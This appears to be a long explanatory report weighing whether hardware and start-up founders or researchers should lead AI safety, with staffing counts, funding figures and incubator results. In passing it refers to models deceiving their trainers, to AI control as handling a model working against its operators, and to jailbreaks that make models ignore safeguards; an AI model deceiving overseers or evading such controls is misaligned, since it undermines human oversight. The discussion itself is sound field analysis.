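# Should hard-technology founders be central to AI safety, or should researchers lead it?

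## What the dispute is about and who has led AI safety so far

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they pursue goals nobody intended. It includes research on how AI models behave, work on laws and institutions, and some engineering, such as securing the data centres that hold the models. Researchers have set the field's direction for most of its history. Some investors, engineers and heads of training programmes now argue that people who start organisations should have more say, and a smaller number specifically want people with experience in chips, data centres and security hardware. Opponents reply that the decisive problems are still unsolved research problems, and that a company ends up working on whatever its customers and investors will pay for.

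Hard technology means products whose main difficulty is physical engineering or deep infrastructure, such as chips, data centres and secure hardware. Investors use similar terms more loosely. Fifty Years, an investment firm with a free sixteen-week course for would-be founders, applies "deep tech" to almost anything that might matter to civilisation. Under the narrow definition, a firm that makes tamper-proof casings for AI chips counts as hard technology, but a start-up that sells software for monitoring AI agents does not, however difficult its code. A founder is someone who starts and runs a company or nonprofit. A research group is a university, nonprofit or government team whose main output is knowledge rather than a product for sale. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable models.

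Being "central" to AI safety could mean deciding which problems the field treats as urgent, receiving most of the money and people, or writing the standards that developers and chip makers have to meet. A group can easily have one of these roles without the others. Hardware is expensive, so a field that chose to build inspection devices for data centres might spend most of its budget on engineering firms while a dozen academics and officials decided what the devices had to verify. A small government institute can write a rule that binds companies many times its size. So even if hard-technology founders should get more money, it doesn't follow that they should choose which problems the field works on.

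### Three claims under one slogan

The broadest claim is that AI safety needs more founders of any kind, whether they start a charity that trains researchers or a for-profit chip company. Its supporters include people who run programmes that train researchers and who think the field gives founders too little respect.

A narrower claim is that the field needs more for-profit companies. *There should be more alignment-driven startups* argues, in part, that if billions go into making AI systems follow human intentions over the next decade, there should be enough capable organisations to take the money, and that a few large successes would make up for many failures. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* bases its case on cybersecurity, an industry it values at $300 billion. It argues that cybersecurity firms did not slow the internet economy down, because businesses and their customers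 needed protection from hackers before they would trust the internet with anything important.

How far the comparison applies depends on what kind of good safety is. An excludable good is one that a seller can withhold from people who do not pay, such as a cinema seat. A public good benefits people whether or not they pay, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A street lamp lights the pavement equally well for every passer-by, so each household has a reason to let its neighbours buy the lamp. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the sleep neighbours lose when a householder pays a band to play in the garden late at night.

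Sellers can limit much of cybersecurity's benefit to paying customers, since a bank that buys a firewall protects itself first. Some AI safety work looks like that. But a published explanation of why models deceive the people training them looks more like a street lamp, which people can benefit from without paying. The damage from a failing model may also fall on people who never bought access to it. The cybersecurity comparison therefore supports the for-profit claim only for safety work that a company can sell to the party at risk.

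The narrowest claim is that AI safety needs builders of hardware and infrastructure in particular. Most published arguments for founders do not make this claim. For example, *Fifty Years Requests for Startups*, which announced an AI track for a programme that helps launch companies, asks for software to supervise groups of AI agents. The hardware claim has no standard statement, so a reader has to assemble it from appeals by people who work on chips and data centres.

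The fullest of these appeals is *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. About forty people met to plan devices that would let an outsider check what a data centre is computing without exposing its owner's secrets. The account describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. It asks for data-centre networking engineers, specialists in programmable chips and hardware security experts. Under the heading of entrepreneurs and founders, it also asks for salespeople, venture capitalists and established companies willing to open a new product line, who would prepare the supply chains for deployment at scale.

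Other sources supply other parts of the claim. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes mechanisms that could check how much computing power a developer used to train a model, or where a chip is. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers money for research on such features. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants kill switches built into the machines.

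Together, this makes a respectable case that AI safety lacks hardware people, but a much weaker case for putting them in charge. The Berkeley account lists founders as one of several groups whose help is needed, alongside diplomats, cryptographers and programme managers, and it does not assign any of them the job of choosing the field's problems.

### From writers to company laboratories

The field began with writers and philosophers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) dates the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to 2005. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded MIRI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Oxford institute. The two developed many of the arguments that advanced AI might threaten human survival, years before anyone had a system to test them on. Some of their readers later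 built such systems. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits this writing with inspiring Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

University groups followed, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Growth was slow until about 2020, according to McAleese's figures. Several nonprofits then started: Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center in 2021, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI in 2022, and METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, in 2023. The British government also started what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. By 2024, neither of the two oldest organisations was still doing technical research. The Oxford institute had closed, and MIRI had turned to advocacy.

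The safety teams of the frontier developers developed alongside the nonprofits, and measured by citations, they now have the most influence on research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six leading American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any one of the universities did. Citations are a rough guide to who sets the agenda, since a company's paper will attract attention just because its models are widely used. Still, these figures make it hard to conclude that academics are leading the field by themselves.

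*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with seventeen specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. The mistakes they saw in the field's history included relying too much on theoretical argument, being insular and neglecting policy for a long time. Some also blamed the community for supporting the leading AI companies and so feeding a race between them. People who want builders to lead can cite the complaint about theory, while those who distrust companies can cite the one about racing. The interviews do little to settle the dispute because the sample was small and loosely chosen, its members disagreed with one another, and nobody from MIRI took part, although many of the seventeen criticised it.

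The choice between founders and academics is partly false, because many of the founders in this history are researchers. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to EA Crux Project, a reference site on AI risk. OpenAI itself began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its co-founders included the machine-learning researchers Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman as well as Altman, who came from start-up investing. Both researchers have since moved to newer companies. FutureSearch lists Sutskever as chief executive of Safe Superintelligence and Schulman as chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab. The nonprofit founders Beth Barnes (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) and Owain Evans (Truthful AI) are also researchers.

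The remaining difference is in experience. These founders came from machine learning and related academic fields. Those who argue for hard-technology founders want people who have, for example, brought a chip into production or built and secured a data centre.

### Where the research is done

Nobody has taken a proper census of AI safety. The counts that exist measure staff, papers or citations, and they rank the institutions differently.

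McAleese made the most useful count of people working in AI safety. He found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time workers each one had. By September 2025 he counted about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. He grouped the technical organisations by research topic. The approximate breakdown below regroups his entries by type of institution and leaves out those that had closed.

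| Type of institution | Technical staff, 2025 | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 280 | 45% | Apart Research (50), METR (31), MATS (20) |
| Companies | 165 | 26% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), Goodfire (29) |
| Universities | 130 | 21% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group (15) |
| Government | 50 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute (50) |

About 90 of the 165 people in companies work at frontier developers. The nonprofit figure is somewhat too high. Apart Research is listed twice, once with 40 people and once with 10, so the true total is nearer 240 or 270. The figure also includes the staff of MATS, a training programme, and Constellation, a shared workspace, some of whom support research without doing it. The university figure is almost certainly too low. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia argued, and McAleese agreed,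 that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and misses researchers who do the same work under another name.

The company figure may be the least reliable of all. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough estimate that she considered small but that is several times larger than McAleese's. According to a summary by Mentat, she arrived at about 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of all staff, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese lists 85 at the first three and has no entry for xAI. If Olson is closer to the truth, companies, not nonprofits, employ the most safety staff. But according to the summary, she did not define "safety role", and content moderators and alignment researchers do very different jobs. The order of the top two rows is therefore best treated as unknown.

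The *AI safety* page of Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The six most productive institutions are all universities or state academies, led by Carnegie Mellon (646 articles) and Tsinghua (588). Google comes seventh with 363, though its articles average about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model selects the articles using a deliberately broad definition of safety. The count omits research that companies don't publish.

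Strauss and colleagues found a similar split within their narrower group, with 795 safety and reliability papers that had an author at one of the six universities and 383 that had an author at one of the five companies. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so they also divided credit for each paper among its authors, giving OpenAI half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. Counted this way, the totals are 438 and 255, and the universities' lead is 1.7 to one instead of about two to one. An AI model helped classify these papers too, and the comparison leaves out nonprofits and governments.

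*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) is the most recent count and covers papers from any type of institution. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Among the organisations that the count tracks by name, MATS led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an academic institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Company researchers often join projects that others lead, so the order changes when the count includes every author rather than only the leading ones. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

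Most of the growth has come from outside this circle. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be checked, only 150 had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Funding is far more concentrated. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in 10. If being central means deciding which work gets funded, Open Philanthropy has had a stronger claim to being central than most founders or professors.

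A great deal of safety work appears outside conference papers, in reports, preprints and blog posts. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, the study of how to safely use a model that may be working against its operators, although whole organisations work on it.

Hard technology is even less visible in these sources. The conference count sorts its papers under seventeen headings, from interpretability (657 papers) down to AI welfare (2), and none is for chips, data centres or secure hardware. McAleese has a category for AI security, but the companies in it, such as Lakera and Gray Swan AI, work on software. ETO lists Nvidia with 83 articles and the engineering firm Robert Bosch with 93, but its definition is too broad to show whether any of those articles concern hardware. The counts can't show whether builders of hard technology are rare in AI safety, or whether they publish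 little and work for firms that nobody classifies as AI safety companies.

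## The case for putting builders at the centre

No single writer makes the whole case. Its parts come from people who run training programmes, invest in start-ups or are building companies themselves. Put together, they make an argument with six premises:

1. AI safety has more willing people and usable ideas than its existing organisations can take in. (This concerns founders of any kind.)
2. A good founder multiplies other people's work by recruiting, training and paying them, while a researcher mostly adds his or her own. (Founders of any kind.)
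3. People in AI safety give researchers more status, pay and access than founders, so too few capable people start organisations. (Founders of any kind.)
4. Sales are a quicker and harsher test of usefulness than grants, and a product reaches people who would never read a paper. (Founders of companies only.)
5. Investors have far more money for AI than donors do, so a company can grow faster than a nonprofit. (Founders of companies only.)
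6. Some safeguards are physical, such as tamper-proof casings and high-security data centres, and nobody can use them until someone has designed and manufactured them. (Hardware builders only.)

The conclusion is that founders should get more money, more respect and more say over what the field works on. Most of the premises support only more money and respect. The fourth supports giving founders more say, because if sales reveal which problems are real, the people making the sales are well placed to choose problems. The sixth supports this only on grounds of feasibility, since an official who has never built a secure device may well demand one that nobody can make.

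### Founders as multipliers

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, set out the first three premises in November 2025. MATS pairs people new to safety research, called fellows, with experienced mentors. According to Kidd, mentor applications are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by a factor of 1.8, but the number of researchers deployed is growing by a factor of only 1.25. He would like the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years.

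If the workforce grows 1.25 times a year, it will be about six times as large after eight years, which is below Kidd's range of 10 to 100 times. Growing tenfold would take a rate of about 1.33 times a year. Growing a hundredfold would take about 1.78, almost exactly the rate at which fellow applications are growing, so the field would reach the top of the range if it could grow as fast as applications do. Kidd's low figure of 1.25 looks sound, because McAleese's count of technical safety staff doubled in three years, or grew roughly 1.26 times a year.

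Kidd concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraints. The figures show that the queue is growing, but not why. Mentor applications are growing fastest, which is evidence against a shortage of supervisors. The limit could still be money, or jobs for fellows once they finish. The extra applicants may also be weaker than earlier ones, or the same people may be applying to several programmes. More founders would help with jobs, and might help with money if they can raise it from new sources, but they would do little about weak applicants.

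Kidd attributes the shortage of founders partly to temperament. The people most alarmed by advanced AI tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, which makes them poorly suited to winning over investors or releasing an unfinished product. A community that recruits through alarm will therefore have too few founders unless it deliberately looks for them. Incentives also favour research, in his account, because research jobs offer more status and pay and better access to offices and advisers. Even the successful founders he lists mostly hold research-heavy roles.

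Kidd traces this to the two movements that popularised AI safety: effective altruism, which tries to find out how to do the most good, and rationalism, an online community that tries to reason more clearly. Academics and individual technology workers founded both, and their members admired original thinking more than the ability to raise money and direct a large staff. He also blames grantmakers for holding back young organisations, sometimes on purpose, while frontier developers doubled or tripled in size each year. People disagree about whether fast growth would lower the quality of research.

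Kidd argues that new organisations would be useful even without more good ideas, because several lines of research could already absorb many more people. These include AI control and scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that do work too difficult for them to check. If good ideas really are scarce, he would fund many unlikely ones through contests and special incubators, expecting a few successes to justify the cost of the rest. He also wants funders to publish lists of organisations they would like someone to start, and career advisers to treat founding as a career of its own. His evidence that such help matters comes partly from his own experience: he says that without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22, he would have struggled to make the connections that MATS needed to expand.

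Kidd declares a conflict of interest, since he is a founder arguing that founders deserve more status. He also calls the piece a collection of "hot takes" with less support than he would like, and credits ChatGPT as co-author. The growth rates are the best-supported part. The claims about temperament and status are an insider's observations, though he has probably watched more people choose between research and founding than most of his critics have.

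This argument does not require a company, let alone a factory. MATS itself is a nonprofit. Kidd mentions firms working on secure AI hardware, such as Lucid Computing and TamperSec, but only as examples of a wider boom in security start-ups.

### Why sell safety?

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes made the commercial half of the case in 2026. They too have a stake in it, since Mawby is building an AI safety company, and Landes works at BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people for work on AI risk, and helped start an incubator there.

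Mawby and Landes first argue that companies find out sooner than research groups when they are wrong. A research group can spend years on the wrong problem if grantmakers and colleagues keep finding the idea persuasive, whereas a company with no customers usually learns of its mistake by running out of money. They even defend some mission drift on these grounds, since a company should abandon an original plan that was bad.

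Products also spread more widely than papers. A paper on catching misbehaving AI agents helps a bank only if somebody there reads it, believes it and builds the tool. A company can sell the bank a finished tool, and the bank's managers can then decide whether it is worth the price, as they would with any other purchase. Mawby and Landes add that governments can more easily require a safeguard once companies can buy it.

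Supporters of putting builders at the centre compare a request to an AI model with a card payment. A payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, and it would be odd to look for fraud only at the bank. A request to a model also passes through several points, including filters, monitoring tools and software that chooses which model should answer. Separate companies can put a check at each of these points without waiting for the frontier developers.

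The essay in Transformer makes a similar case from an investor's side. Its author, Geoff Ralston, is a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator and now runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in the kind of company he recommends. The fund's holdings include Lucid Computing, which offers cryptographic proof of where an AI computation takes place, and the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents. Ralston asks whether such firms can become lasting businesses and answers that "they must". His answer reflects how badly he thinks the world needs them, but it isn't evidence that they will find customers. He also accepts that markets alone are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including the loss of control over AI systems.

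*Don't default to nonprofit* (July 2026), by Manifund, a nonprofit platform that channels donations to projects, gives founders a more careful rule. It advises them to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. If founders can withhold their product from people who don't pay, and its users have money, they should consider a company. Research for publication, public advocacy and help for people who cannot pay fit better in a nonprofit. So does a watchdog over AI developers, which probably should not take their money.

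For work that either donors or customers could fund, Manifund stresses the speed of feedback. Donors typically decide every three to twelve months and have to guess what other people will want, while customers know what they want and can respond within days or even seconds. The difference is real, but it favours products whose benefits show quickly. A customer can see within a week whether a tool saves time, but nobody can tell that soon whether it has made a disaster in 2030 less likely.

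Manifund also argues that an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold is worth far more to an organisation than a charity's tax advantage. Gifts to a charity are tax-deductible, so a donor taxed at 37% can give $100 at a cost of $63, and the charity ends up with 59% more money. A 10% chance of gaining nine times its present size adds 90% on average, so growth has only a modest advantage on Manifund's own numbers. Manifund also counts size as a benefit, which it is only if the larger organisation still does what its founder intended.

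### How much more money is there?

Mawby and Landes put venture capital for AI at about $190 billion in 2025. That total covers the whole AI industry, including frontier developers, so a safety start-up could never have competed for most of it. Their main example has the same weakness. They compare the $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised in one round with what some of the largest safety grantmakers give away in a year. But Flapping Airplanes is an AI research company looking for ways to train models on less data, so its success with investors is weak evidence of demand for safety.

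Goodfire is a better example. It works on interpretability, the study of how AI models function internally, and sells tools based on that research. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. That is roughly four times the £27 million that the Alignment Project, a government-led international grant programme set up by UK AISI, had in total when it named its first 60 recipients. BlueDot Impact makes smaller grants to people starting new organisations, and has awarded $1.5 million across 19 of them.

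Replying to a critic, one of the two authors added that "by some estimates" capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, gets roughly 250 times as much funding as safety. If capabilities funding were $190 billion, safety funding would be $760 million, enough for about four grantmakers of the size they have in mind. That ratio is plausible, but it depends on what one counts. Including developers' spending on data centres would make the gap much wider, and including the salaries of their own safety teams would narrow it. The ratio is best read as a rough indication that safety gets well under 1% of the money.

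The author used it to argue that the field should worry less about backing a harmful company and more about missing a very good one. AE Studio, a software consultancy, had drawn a similar lesson in its earlier post, *There should be more alignment-driven startups*. The company argued that capabilities work is already so large that anything a safety start-up added to it would be negligible. This may be true of any one start-up, but the combined contribution of many might not be negligible.

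Philanthropic funding for AI safety is fragile as well as small. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a 2026 essay, cites the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, then shut down in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it collapsed. A company with several investors is less exposed to the collapse of any one of them, provided others want to invest in its business.

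The contrast between rich investors and poor donors may already be out of date. By July 2026 Manifund expected philanthropic funding for AI safety to grow a hundredfold, largely from fortunes made at Anthropic and OpenAI. It worried that the number of good grantmakers couldn't grow nearly as fast. That shortage provides a different argument for companies, which is that customers and investors can choose which projects to fund when there are too few trusted people to do it. This argument is stronger for the next few years because it doesn't depend on donors staying poor.

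### What does a sale prove?

A sale shows that a buyer wants a product, but not that the product reduces risk to anyone else, and much of the harm that AI safety is meant to prevent would fall on other people. A bank that buys software to monitor its AI agents, for example, is paying to avoid botched transactions and leaked customer data. If the same agents could help an outsider attack a power grid, the bank would have little reason to pay extra for a monitor that detected it. A seller who follows the revenue will improve the monitor's ability to catch the bank's own problems and neglect its ability to catch threats to others.

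Supporters of companies concede much of this. Manifund says that making money does not prove that a company is doing good, and lists harm to outsiders first among the ways a company can make money without doing good. In its post, AE Studio admits that customer feedback measures what society believes about a problem, which may differ from the problem itself. It also takes seriously the worry that companies will prefer methods that suit today's models and fail on more powerful ones. Kat Woods, quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, thinks nonprofits distort a founder's incentives slightly and companies distort them massively, because customers rarely care whether their purchases improve the world.

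Prince and Josh, former interns at Entrepreneurs First, which helps people build start-ups from scratch, argue for companies by defining impact as magnitude times direction. They think people in AI safety focus too much on direction and too little on magnitude. But if the direction is negative, a larger magnitude makes the result worse, so the formula favours start-ups only after someone has settled the direction by other means. The interns admit that keeping a growing company pointed the right way is hard. An audience can shape the work even before anyone has sold anything. In one small example, the interns called their competition for would-be founders an AI "security" event instead of an AI "safety" one to broaden its appeal.

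The best answer to the objection is that grants fail the same test. A grant shows that a grantmaker liked a proposal, and Mawby and Landes point out that researchers also have reasons to stray from reducing risk, such as the need to publish at prestigious conferences. Neither sales nor grants measure risk directly, so they should be compared by how closely each tracks it. For the bank's monitoring software, sales are probably the better guide, because the bank will notice if the software fails. For protection against a rare catastrophe, both customers and donors may not learn whether it works until it is too late, but the donor is at least trying to fund that protection.

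Builders can also try to change what buyers want. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* argues that companies mostly act on safety when lawsuits, fines or nervous investors make neglect expensive. According to the essay, the chatbot company Character.AI announced new safety features only after bereaved families sued it. On this view, law and liability would make companies pay for harm to outsiders, so they would spend money to avoid it.

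That would bring sales closer to the goal, but some of the essay's own evidence shows that the link between them can be weak. After California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, the company introduced technical restrictions and limited image generation to paying subscribers. The subscription requirement reduced the number of people who could make the images, but it also gave non-subscribers a reason to subscribe. Legislators and courts also need to understand the risks to decide which harms companies should pay for, and sales cannot give them that understanding in advance.

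The same difficulty affects a market Manifund hopes to see. In announcing its own incubator, Manifund tells founders that charities with new money from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation can buy services from companies. They can, but the income would still come from donors and reflect their judgement about what reduces risk. A company selling to charities gets quicker feedback than one waiting for a grant, but not from an independent source.

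The fourth premise is therefore only partly right. Sales are good evidence that a tool works and that people will use it, and safety researchers often lack such evidence. But the builders' claim to set direction depends on sales also showing which dangers deserve attention first, and sales are poor evidence of that.

### What have the incubators produced?

Several programmes already act on the argument for putting builders at the centre. Incubators help people form organisations, and accelerators give intensive help to young ones, though the programmes use these terms loosely.

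Some programmes help people start companies. Seldon Labs runs an accelerator in San Francisco for AI security and assurance start-ups. It invests in each team and helps it choose a problem, make its first sales and handle governance. Surplus, which Manifund organises with the shared workspace Mox, offers three months of seed funding, advice and introductions. It might give a grant to a determined nonprofit, though the organisers warn that they will try to talk the team out of being one. Entrepreneurs First ran a cohort called def/acc for companies that build defensive technologies, including some that may have little bearing on AI risk. Fifty Years offers an AI track of its free 5050 course, and ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* describes a British version that the firm launched with ARIA, a government research agency.

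Others accept either legal form. Catalyze Impact offers mentors, help finding a co-founder, a stipend on request, and access to donors and investors (*AI safety incubation program applications open*). Halcyon Futures combines a nonprofit with a venture fund. It provides seed money, introduces co-founders and joins boards, according to the grants directory Granted AI. BlueDot Impact advertises its Incubator Week as a five-day program with expenses paid and up to $200,000 available.

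The counts below come from the programmes, their founders or, for def/acc, a company that took part.

| Programme | Organisations or teams | Other reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Seldon Lab | Three companies named from the first batch; six teams in the second | First batch raised over $10 million and sold to xAI and Anthropic |
| Catalyze Impact | 11 from a pilot with over 200 applicants | Participants not enabled to found an organisation reported saving 11 months on average |
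| Halcyon Futures | More than 20 | Over $300 million in later funding |
| 5050 (Fifty Years) | 78 across all subjects | No separate figure for AI safety |
| def/acc (Entrepreneurs First) | No total | TamperSec credits it with support |
| Incubator Week (BlueDot) | Seven people and six written proposals in the first round | Unclear at the end whether any pair would found something together |
| Surplus | First round began in late July 2026 | None yet |

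These numbers can't be added together, because some organisations appear in more than one programme. TamperSec took part in both Catalyze's pilot and def/acc, and credits two other supporters. Luthien, which builds tools for AI control, was in Catalyze's pilot and later pitched at the demo day for Seldon Lab's second batch. The 5050 total is the least relevant to AI safety. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* gives it as the record of the whole course, before the turn to AI, and the alumni companies that Fifty Years highlights include makers of cancer treatments, lithium chemicals and recyclable clothing.

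The totals also don't show what the programmes caused. When a commenter asked what difference Seldon had made to its first batch, its co-founder Esben Kran claimed responsibility for at least $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6% of the $10 million headline figure. He also credited Seldon with one company's successful funding round, with blocking an investor he considered predatory, and with helping companies re-register in a form that names a public purpose. This help may well be worth more than the investment, but outsiders would find it hard to check. Andon Labs, one of the batch's best-known members, had already been through another accelerator, Y Combinator, whose page *Andon Labs* lists it in the winter 2024 batch.

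Halcyon's figure raises the same problem on a larger scale. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that it helped new organisations raise more than $300 million within two years. One very successful company can dominate such a total. Halcyon gave Goodfire early help through career grants, as McCormick discussed on The Delphi Podcast, and Goodfire's latest round alone was worth $150 million. A fundraising total doesn't show whether Halcyon found Goodfire's founders before anyone else would have or merely backed people who were going to succeed anyway, which is what a funder would want to know.

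Catalyze Impact made itself easier to judge than most by setting targets in advance. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* aimed for at least 30% of its organisations, or four of the eleven, to raise over $1 million each within a year, and for good research within two years, such as four papers at leading conferences. The results in its *Catalyze is hiring*, by contrast, rest on participants' own estimates of how much time the programme saved them. People who have just had free help and a stipend are likely to estimate generously, and they can't observe what they would have done without the programme.

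BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* reports that the first Incubator Week aimed to find at least one pair of co-founders ready to build something, and that its organisers were still working out whether they had succeeded.

The work the programmes support fits the first three premises better than the commercial premises. At least seven of the eleven organisations that Catalyze Impact introduced were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits. BlueDot Impact tells applicants to its *Incubator Week* that a nonprofit is often the best fit for AI safety work and that a company's incentives line up well with impact only "in rare cases". This advice is much more cautious than the argument Landes made with Mawby, even though Landes helped to start the programme.

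Hardware builders get the least support. One of the five ideas in *Fifty Years Requests for Startups* is a company that would protect data centres to the standard of classified facilities, but the other four are mainly software and services. TamperSec was the only member of Catalyze's pilot making security hardware for AI chips, and it was looking for up to $1.5 million to hire engineers and speed up development. Goodfire raised about a hundred times that in one round. Surplus answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it takes start-ups outside software.

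## The case for keeping researchers in the lead

In most industries, a founder who misunderstands the problem loses customers and has to change course. The most detailed critic of Kidd's essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, argued that safety work cannot rely on this correction because market forces do not favour safety. The people who run safety organisations therefore need to understand the danger themselves and have their own ways of noticing when they are wrong. The critic thinks people acquire both by working on the field's central problems and publishing their reasoning, or by learning for a long time from someone who has.

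This is the main reason for wanting researchers to lead. Six narrower arguments support it, and builders have a reply to each.

### An unsolved problem makes a poor product

An inspector can check a finished bridge against a safety standard, but nobody can yet write such a standard for an AI system more capable than the people supervising it. Specialists do not agree on what they are trying to prevent. Many of the seventeen specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected. In a separate survey, people working on existential risk put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at between 5% and 95%, with a median of 25%.

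A founder has to bet on one of these views before designing a product. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, the founder of Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, describes the conflicting advice that founders get. People who propose a company to test models hear that it will only do the developers' work for them, while those who work on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, hear that they are missing the core of the problem. Sometimes the same adviser gives the opposite opinion a month later.

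Builders answer that waiting for agreement is a mistake. Mawby and Landes say in *AI safety needs startups* that only experience can show where the risks are worst, and that researchers who never see AI in everyday use will miss important details. AE Studio adds in *There should be more alignment-driven startups* that progress may require expensive experiments that existing organisations are too hesitant to fund. Investors might fund them if the potential returns were large enough.

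This reply is partly right, because a company can start without a settled product. Goodfire raised its money while interpretability was still an open research topic. But a company eventually needs buyers who can tell whether its product works. Buyers can judge a tool that finds faults in today's models, but neither they nor the company can yet run the decisive test of a method meant to control a much more capable future system. A research group can't run that test either, but it can publish the finding that a promising method fails, which a company would find hard to sell.

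### Why experience might have to come first

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, generally advises people to found a safety organisation only after working in the field. Unlike a junior researcher, who can defer to a mentor, a founder has to keep judging what is most worth doing, usually with nobody to defer to and often without clear signs of mistakes. Nanda thinks there is a good chance that a founder who judges badly will end up with a mediocre organisation. He applies this warning even to groups that adopt an existing research agenda, and thinks most attempts to start mechanistic interpretability organisations are doomed. He thinks field-building is somewhat safer but still takes strong connections and a sense of what will work.

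Kidd replied by pointing to Nanda's own career. When Kidd first approached him about becoming a MATS mentor, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, little mentoring experience. Kidd thinks Nanda has since become one of the field's most effective mentors. He believes people learn to found organisations the way they learn to do research, mainly by doing it. He also thinks a healthy start-up scene should contain many small organisations that fail.

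The example is weaker than it looks. Nanda was already a researcher when Kidd took a chance on him, so he had some of the experience he now recommends. The stakes were also lower, since a poor mentor might waste a few people's summer rather than commit a whole staff to the wrong problem for years, as a poor founder can.

Nanda's evidence is also thin. He said he struggled to think of an organisation that had done well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder. Another commenter asked whether Apollo Research had anyone like that when it began. The only person anyone named was its chief operating officer, who joined soon after the start, and a third commenter could find no AI safety work in his record. Apollo may therefore be a prominent exception.

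Builders can also argue that a researcher who has spent ten years pleasing conference reviewers and grantmakers may have learned their tastes instead of which problems matter. Kidd's most detailed critic thinks the best organisations came from people who wrote a lot and developed a good picture of the problem while running them, but admits that "even this isn't a great predictor".

The two sides moved closer during the exchange. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research start-ups, but he still thinks that people without research skills can start organisations for training, advocacy or products and learn on the job. His opponents reply that an advocate also has to know what to advocate and why, and that someone who doesn't understand a field is unlikely to build it well.

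### What investors will fund

Venture capitalists look for companies that might grow enormously, and few safety problems offer a market of that size. Coordinal's founder found it hard to name any such problems outside cybersecurity and evaluations, and the organisation was moving towards nonprofit status when the post appeared. A commenter on Kidd's essay warned that looking for ideas investors will fund is likely to turn up ideas that sound impressive but do nothing for safety.

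In the discussion of *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong said that almost all start-ups are good for the world, and that the harmful exceptions mostly try to build very powerful AI or use AI to speed up AI research. People in AI safety are unusually likely to start such companies, he argued, because they expect these technologies to arrive and most other people do not. That expectation gives them a commercial advantage, so founders from the community who look for profit will tend to find it in the products the community fears most.

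Kidd's most detailed critic expected many young founders to end up selling reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks that developers use to train their models. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic answered that the environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more sellers would appear within a year or two. Another commenter thought the environments could be useful, because developers can also use them to train models to lie less and respect security limits.

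The 150 organisations in Kidd's comparison include many nonprofits, which never had to attract investors. Testing the argument requires knowing how many *venture-backed* safety companies moved into harmful work, and nobody in the exchange had counted them.

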